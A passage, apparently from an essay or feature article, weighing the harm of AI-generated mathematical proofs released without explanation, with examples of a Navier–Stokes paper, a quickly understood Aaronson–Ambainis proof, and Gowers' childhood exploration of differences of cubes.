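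The autumn's results partly support both sides. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper was just what the medallists had complained about, a landmark result without a usable explanation of how it was reached. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof, two months later, also came from AI, but specialists could explain it almost at once. The company had held the result back until Anthropic's model was close to release, which gave the specialists time to work through it. So the harm depends a good deal on how a laboratory releases a proof and whether a few experts are ready for it. Four experts worked through that one theorem, and nobody could provide as many for each of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release.

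The concern about students in the declaration is harder to judge. Quanta Magazine reports that Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study, has a similar concern that mathematicians may lose direct experience of understanding. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for cubes. He wrote down 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 and took the differences, 7, 19, 37, 61, then the differences of those, 12, 18, 24, which go up by 6 each time. He never got a proof, but he discovered a general rule about powers and understood the subject much better when he met it later. He learned from the problem because he did not know that Euler had solved it more than 200 years earlier.
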